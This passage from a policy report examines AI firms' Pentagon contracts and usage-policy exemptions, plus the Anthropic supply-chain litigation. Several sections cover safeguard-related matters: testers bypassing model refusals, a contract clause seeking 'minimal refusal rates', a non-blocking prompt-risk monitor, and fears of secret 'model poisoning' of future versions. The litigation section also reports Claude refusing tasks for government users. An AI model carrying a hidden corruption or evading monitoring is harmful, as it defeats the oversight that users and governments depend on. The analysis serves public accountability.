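In every row the supplier decides, but some policies give an outsider more help in checking compliance than others. OpenAI's list of unsupported uses is the most helpful, because a legislator can quote it to the company or to an agency and ask whether a given project complies. OpenAI itself has warned against depending on written rules alone. When it announced its Pentagon agreement in early 2026, it accused other laboratories of removing technical safeguards and relying "primarily on usage policies" in national security work. The accusation came from a competitor and named nobody, but it describes the danger fairly.

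### Exemptions for cyber defence and testing

Some exemptions are narrower because the developer ties them to one kind of work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security teams adjusted safeguards so they can look for software flaws. Since 30 November 2026, verified teams in the US public sector have been able to use Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's most advanced cybersecurity model, in a section of Amazon's cloud built for government work. They have to apply first, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The programme's purpose and approval process are public, and private companies can also apply. This is a better model for an exemption than a private negotiation, but it still needs monitoring because a team that can find flaws to fix could also exploit them.

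OpenAI has made similar arrangements outside the United States. By July 2026 it had cyber defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI named these partners in its announcement but did not describe what safeguards it had relaxed for them or who would check their use. OpenAI says it considers democratic governance, human rights and meaningful oversight when choosing partners. It also concedes that some important US allies do not fit a "democracy-based framework" and that strategic alignment may count in their favour. Oversight is a more serious problem in those countries, because a government without strong courts or an independent parliament may have nobody in the country to question how it uses a model.

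Government testers have a different reason to want fewer safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test advanced models for dangerous abilities. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon even if it refuses when asked, so testers may need to bypass its refusals or use a version without them.

Under the published policies, official testers need the developer's permission to try to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic forbids deliberate attempts to bypass its restrictions without prior authorisation, and OpenAI forbids both "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. These rules make sense for the general public, but they leave an official tester dependent on the goodwill of the company it is testing unless a law or an agreement entitles it to test.

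In 2024 Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart. OpenAI describes a growing partnership with the UK government on cybersecurity, testing and evaluation. Neither company's announcement included terms for handling test models, such as which staff could use them, whether they had reduced safeguards, or when access would end.

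Testing is probably among the safest reasons for an exemption, since it is meant to find dangers before other people do. However, a model without safeguards would be just as useful to an intelligence agency as to a testing institute, and both belong to the same government. The developer and the institute could publish a rule that only named teams may use such a model, only for testing, and that they must give it up afterwards. Publishing this rule would not reveal the test questions or results.

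## The Pentagon contracts: what the available texts say

A signed contract can override a developer's usage policy, so the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies matter more to its analysts than the companies' published policies do. No complete agreement for classified use is public, and the partial evidence falls into three grades.

The best evidence of what the contracts say is wording that a party to them has published under its own name. OpenAI has published several clauses, but it chose which ones to show. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI warned in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that other clauses could undermine them.

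Officials have released AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request official documents, but they blacked out large parts of them. In one important case, the Pentagon says it handed over the wrong version.

Press reports about contracts that neither side has published are the weakest evidence. Nearly everything known about Google's classified deal comes from such reports. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, the phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Information, and Google has never confirmed the specific terms.

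OpenAI and the Pentagon could answer most of the open questions about their agreement by publishing it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quotes her reply and discloses that the outlet is suing OpenAI over copyright. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told the reporter that only the full text could clear up the confusion.

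### The clauses of 28 February

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement for classified use on 27 February 2026, and OpenAI published extracts the next day. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI did not identify those protocols.

Procurement law did not force OpenAI to accept such a broad permission. As Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains, suppliers may restrict how the government uses their products, and the extent depends on the purchasing route and the negotiations. OpenAI could therefore have sought bans that go further than the law. The extracts do contain limits, but they take most of their content from laws and policies that already bind the Pentagon:

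- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Where none of them requires it, this clause has no effect.
- It will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval "under the same authorities".
- Any handling of private information for intelligence must comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional limit on searches), two intelligence statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The executive order is a presidential instruction on intelligence gathering.
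- The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".
- It may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit.

OpenAI summarises its position in much firmer terms than the extracts use, with statements such as "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance". A State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026). The official's description is closer to the extracts.

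Several of the strongest protections appear only in OpenAI's commentary. The company has not quoted clauses that guarantee its control of the safety stack, the cloud-only deployment or the involvement of its security-cleared staff. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only deployment rules out. That argument covers a drone that carries its own model, but it is less reassuring about a model in a data centre that picks targets and sends them to a weapon over a network.

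### Data bought from brokers

The ban on unconstrained monitoring in OpenAI's February extracts had an obvious gap, because it covered only "private information". A data broker's files on where people travel, what they read online and how they spend money might not count as private, since they are for sale. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including data from brokers, but the Pentagon refused.

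Amodei had complained about this gap in the law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that an agency that buys enough of this data and has AI analyse it may end up "in effect, engaging in mass surveillance of Americans". Under the February wording, an analyst could have argued that the ban didn't cover purchased records of the journalist's travel.

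OpenAI's early answers did not resolve the dispute over the law. A spokesperson restated the law, telling Axios that the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions, with strict oversight and privacy limits. Asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercial data at scale, Mulligan replied that the department "has no legal authority to do this". But The Intercept points to a 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that describes the Defense Department doing so. In 2021 the Pentagon also told Senator Ron Wyden that Defense Intelligence Agency lawyers had approved the agency's use of purchased location data without a warrant.

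After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences. Under one, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. Under the other, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at the time that the two sides had agreed on this language but not formally signed it.

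This is a real improvement, since an agency can no longer claim that data falls outside the contract just because it came from a broker. The new text does not mention freely available information, such as the journalist's social-media posts, but the general ban on domestic surveillance could still cover it.

### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

The March wording depends heavily on the word "intentionally". Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or requires someone to handle foreseeable by-products. An analyst who asks for a profile of the journalist by name is plainly acting intentionally. But if the analyst asks for a map of everyone who has met a certain foreign official, and the map includes the journalist's movements and contacts, the agency can say that it never set out to watch the journalist.

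Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and it can be very large. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking.

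The government also uses "surveillance" more narrowly than most people do. Laperruque explains that it has long applied the word to collecting data but not to searching data it already holds. On that view, even a search for the journalist by name might not count. The March text weakens this reading because it mentions the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement, but the published extracts do not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would regard building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson is not a neutral witness, since he co-founded a political group that receives some of its money from Anthropic, but Laperruque has a similar worry based on the government's past arguments.

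The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the Pentagon must obey both the law and a separate promise not to spy on Americans, or that the promise covers only what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the structure of the published text favours the second, narrower reading, and that the Pentagon would be the one interpreting it.

The law gives less protection than the list of statutes suggests. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one of the laws the contract cites. Laperruque adds that no independent court has ruled on whether agencies may buy commercial data on Americans, and that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning. That secrecy makes it hard to check a promise to follow the law as the government interprets it.

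OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services under this agreement, but it has not published a clause that excludes them. OpenAI's website says serving them would require "a new agreement", while Altman described "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to arrange. Carson doubted that the provision existed. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful but asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run its requests. According to the newsletter writer Jack Poulson, OpenAI had a contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it made the announcement. That contract does not contradict the exclusion, because Cyber Command is a combat command, but one officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

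### Whether the contract freezes today's law

In response to worries about future changes in the law, OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The Pentagon would therefore have to meet current standards even if Congress or a later defence secretary relaxed them. This would be a valuable protection, particularly for weapons, where the department can rewrite its own policy.

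The published text gives this claim little support. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, tested it against the extracts, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law, and found that it "appears to be incorrect". Of the authorities in the extracts, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons carries a full date, 25 January 2023. That date appears in a sentence about testing, while the sentence on human control refers only to what "law, regulation, or Department policy requires" and gives no date. The years in titles such as the National Security Act of 1947 identify the statutes but do not fix a version of them.

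An unpublished clause may freeze the law that the contract relies on. But even a perfect freeze would offer limited protection against surveillance, because the frozen law would still let agencies buy the journalist's records, and government lawyers could still change how they interpret the same words.

### Termination as a remedy

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it, "as with any contract". Altman has admitted that he worries about a future dispute over what is legal. "If we have to take on that fight we will," he wrote, but he conceded that it exposed the company to some risk.

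Tillipman explains that under ordinary government procurement rules, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. Many of the AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form outside those rules, in which the supplier has only the rights it negotiated. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's original 2025 award was an agreement of this type, and the later documents describe the classified deal as an expansion of it. OpenAI's right to terminate therefore probably depends on contract terms that no outsider has seen.

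Termination is also poorly suited to stopping a single abuse. OpenAI would first have to discover the profile of the journalist and conclude that it broke the contract, and by then the agency would already have the profile. Termination would also withdraw the model from every lawful user. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the more meaningful protection because it could block a request as it happens, although how much it could detect on a classified network is a separate technical question.

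She also asks which term takes precedence if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests he would put lawful use first. Altman told employees that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The protection therefore depends partly on OpenAI staying ahead of less demanding competitors.

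### The documents released in September 2026

The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and their later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics to "warfighting".

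The agreements allow for much closer cooperation than a software sale. The Pentagon could give the companies briefings on missions and threats, and data for testing models on military tasks. In return, the companies would advise on AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models. All four contracts mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weaker evidence than she suggests, because such systems need not be weapons, but it shows how broad the agreed purposes were.

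An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. This supports OpenAI's statement that its staff are involved. But the job described is to help government employees set up and use the system, so the amendment does not show that the engineers act as inspectors.

The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released papers from Google and xAI have no such section. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements when it published, so this compares OpenAI's later contract with its rivals' earlier ones.

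#### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must deliver. It defines them as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

Some evidence suggests that this was the final text. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the outlet had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. In a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. When The Intercept asked, the Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon said this was the signed version.

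Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation. Days afterwards, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the clause and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not establish whether an earlier version contained it.

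OpenAI's denial is specific, and a document in the government's possession could easily disprove it. The paper signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted something numbered P00003, but that may not have been this text. But the government has not explained how a draft passed its review and why its own lawyer then confirmed it. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have released the correct version. The 27 February amendment has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

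Both sides accept that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". That may be too strong, since a developer could reduce refusals on military planning and keep them for profiling citizens, but nothing in the clause would require this distinction. OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. To test that statement, an auditor would need the final wording and the model's answers to a set of requests, including some for illegal acts.

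### Google, xAI and the eight-company announcement

Google's reported contract uses softer language on the disputed uses than OpenAI's. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which relies on The Information, the parties agree that the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, and that neither is its intended purpose. The clause ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI's clauses use "shall not" for surveillance and "will not" for autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether Google's condition about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, an agency could profile thousands of citizens as long as a suitable official supervised the work.

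The contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Taken literally, this leaves Google free to object to unlawful decisions, but the Pentagon would normally decide first whether its own conduct was lawful. Google also reportedly promised to adjust its filters on request, which Bullock understands to mean that it must remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants. He told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's did not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's deal "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

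Google has defended the arrangement without discussing these terms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company offers access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", under standard industry terms. If Google does run the model on its own equipment, it may have some technical ability to monitor use, but the reported parts of the contract don't show whether it is allowed to.

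Less is known about xAI's agreement. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and a defence official confirmed the deal to Axios, but xAI did not respond to questions and neither side has published any of the text.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and names two classified network environments, Impact Levels 6 and 7. It quotes no clauses and mentions no limit beyond legality. It also does not state whether the agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI replaced the earlier ones, so it is unclear whether the March surveillance clauses still apply. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the department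 had given "virtually no details".

Some of these companies also supply the cloud services through which customers use other developers' models, so a developer's own agreement with the Pentagon may not cover every way its model reaches a user. Tillipman gives the example of Claude, which the military has used on classified networks through Palantir's Maven system. In such cases, the important restrictions may be in a private contract between the developer and the intermediary, which a request for government records might not uncover.

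### The agreements and the four instruments

The table scores each set of agreements on its published, released or reported terms. "Unknown" means the evidence does not settle whether a term exists.

| Agreement | Usage log | Audit right | Scope limit | Legislative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prototype agreements, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: very broad military purposes | Unknown |
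| OpenAI, classified use, February and March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown: OpenAI says it can verify compliance, but the oversight section is blacked out | Partial: limits on surveillance and weapons, mostly tied to existing law | None in the published clauses |
| xAI, classified use, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: reportedly any lawful use | Unknown |
| Google, classified use, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: reported wording that certain uses "should not" occur | Unknown |
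| Eight companies, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: "lawful operational use" | Unknown |

The Pentagon may well keep detailed logs, and the redacted section of OpenAI's contract may give somebody a strong right to inspect them. The government could reveal whether these terms exist without describing any military operation. For instance, it could publish how long it keeps logs and which officials may read them without releasing the logs themselves.

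Even if the contract terms were better, most of the possible forums could not enforce them, because, as Tillipman notes, these agreements bind only the parties that signed them. A congressional committee could not enforce OpenAI's surveillance clause, and a journalist probably couldn't either. The parties can also change the terms by agreement, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days of their first announcement. Public pressure led them to tighten the wording that time, but the public might not hear about a later amendment that loosened it.

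## What the Anthropic litigation put on record

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better documented than any of the contracts because Anthropic sued and the government had to give the courts its reasons. The government filed the papers behind its decision on a public docket, including emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, and people on both sides gave sworn statements. Judge Rita Lin reviews this material in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also details how much control a developer keeps once its model runs on a classified network.

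### What each side proposed

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms, since March 2025. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The 2024 exceptions had left malicious cyber operations banned, so the exemption had apparently grown a good deal. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout.

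In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei and Michael then argued by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 and exchanged draft contract language.

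Lin's order quotes their arguments but not the draft clauses. On surveillance, Amodei repeated his public argument that the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended". That concern applies directly to OpenAI's later contract, which bans only intentional surveillance. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail and presented them as reflecting knowledge of how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

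Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concludes that Michael and Amodei were arguing over who decides how the military uses AI, rather than over access to Claude. But the remaining differences in wording may have been small. On 4 March, a day after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a security risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

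### The ultimatum and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. In an account the government did not dispute, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security.

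Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post that also forbade the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Hegseth relied on two laws that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under one of them, a 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

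| | Section 3252 | Section 4713, from a 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Also acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation, 2-1, on 25 September 2026 |

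The early orders also differed. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The government soon retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Its lawyers told Lin that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban.

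### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed a red line. If that were true, the Pentagon would have had a serious reason to remove the model.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that the company could do none of this. According to the declarations that Lin's order summarises, Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The company cannot read the military's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it for use.

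Claude Gov includes a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it would not know if an analyst's request to profile the journalist received a high score. The order does not specify who can read the scores or how long they are kept. But their existence means the government's side has some form of usage log, which the published contracts leave unclear.

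Michael changed his account within a week. In a declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the real threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly corrupt a future version.

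It is reasonable to worry about a hidden change in a new model, which is close to the hidden loyalty that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. But any developer could make such a change, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. The government also offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a change, and did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic software already in use had found anything malicious.

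Anthropic's employees had an obvious interest in playing down the company's control. However, the Pentagon runs these systems and could easily have contradicted them, so their account is probably reliable for models deployed this way. It also shows that Anthropic's red lines were weak, because the company fought for months over two bans without being able to check whether the Pentagon followed them. Lin records that the limits in the Pentagon's usage policy were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

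One part of the Pentagon's complaint has more substance. Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a red line. Lin describes this as an offer of flexibility, and she found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operations. Even so, a commander could not rely on a phone call to a supplier in the middle of a battle, so Michael had reason to object.

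### The California ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in the post where Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and in the memo where Michael complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

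The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had silently refused the contract term. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two bans had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and the July 2025 contract. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March. The emails stayed cordial, and negotiations continued while Hegseth was punishing the company in public. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

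The Northern District of California also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had misused section 3252. Lin reasoned that Congress wrote the law to address covert sabotage, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly. She refused to treat a company as a potential adversary for asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

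Lin's procedural findings matter for legislative review. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote the assessment here while negotiating with the company he was assessing. The government called these errors harmless and noted that Congress had not asked for more information. Lin answered that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper briefing. That is true, but a notice requirement is a weak check when committees do not object to a notice that omits the required information.

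Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the other case, thinks Lin undervalued the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can avoid that problem by buying from someone else. She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

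### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. He added that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, the January capture of Venezuela's president, had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

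These facts are weaker evidence than they seem. The refusals Lin examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

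The majority relied heavily on the wording of the 2018 law. Because the law covers manipulation by "any person", they held that a supplier needs no bad motive to fall under it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's summary of the opinion, quotes the statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted for argument's sake that Anthropic had no remote switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he had already told the lawyers at the May hearing to "forget about the concern about the kill switch". The majority reasoned that the Pentagon still needs new versions of the model, and Anthropic shapes each of them through training.

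Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and didn't change Hegseth's mind. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 because that law is narrower.

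Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" after sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, she read the word to mean deceptive acts intended to subvert a system. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

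Henderson has the better argument about consequences. Every developer trains its models to do some things and not others, so on the majority's reading nearly all of them "manipulate" their products, and the secretary decides which ones count as a danger. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The majority can reply that Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in section 3252, and that courts should give those broader words some effect.

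On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), so neither result is final.

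### Consequences for scope limits

The D.C. Circuit made it riskier for suppliers to keep scope limits, though it did not forbid them. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse can count as manipulation that denies the Pentagon a function. A limit written only into the contract does not protect the supplier either, because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on one. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Few companies would accept that loss to keep a limit when they cannot check whether the Pentagon follows it.

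OpenAI's position shows how much now depends on the secretary's discretion. If OpenAI controls the safety stack, as it says, it has far more power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The Pentagon has not designated OpenAI a risk, but it could if the safety stack blocked something it wanted, and OpenAI's managers presumably know that.

The rulings also discourage suppliers from asking questions. A developer that hears of a troubling use is one of the few outsiders able to ask about it, but a cautious company would now tell its staff not to. In this case, an executive asked a contractor a question and took no further action, and the Pentagon cited the question as evidence of a threat to national security. Lin rejected that inference, while the D.C. Circuit accepted the resulting uncertainty as part of the Pentagon's case.

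Lin's First Amendment ruling protects suppliers' right to state their limits and argue for them, but it does not require a customer to accept those limits. The CCIA, a computer industry association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the later ruling leaves contractors less certain about what the government may treat as a risk. Rozenshtein also filed a brief on Anthropic's side. One can oppose a supplier's veto, as he does, and still think the government should not punish a supplier for asking for one.

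Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse Americans' purchased data in bulk, or when a weapon may attack without human approval. Both cases concerned how the government treated a supplier, and nobody who might have been under surveillance was a party. The courts also did not examine whether the military had ever used Claude in either of the banned ways, and Anthropic could not have told them because it could not see the prompts. The meaning of the surveillance ban is unsettled, because Lin never had to define "mass surveillance". If a profile of one journalist is not "mass" surveillance, an analyst could have compiled it without violating the ban that Anthropic went to court over.

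## What governments' own rules require

Where statutes and courts don't settle what the Pentagon may do with AI, the answer depends mostly on rules the executive branch writes for itself. The main American rules are public, apart from some classified annexes. But presidents and defence secretaries can replace them without a vote, and both did so in 2026.

### The Biden framework of 2024

On 24 October 2024 the Biden administration issued its *National Security Memorandum on AI*, known as NSM-25. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set detailed rules for AI in national security systems at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments.

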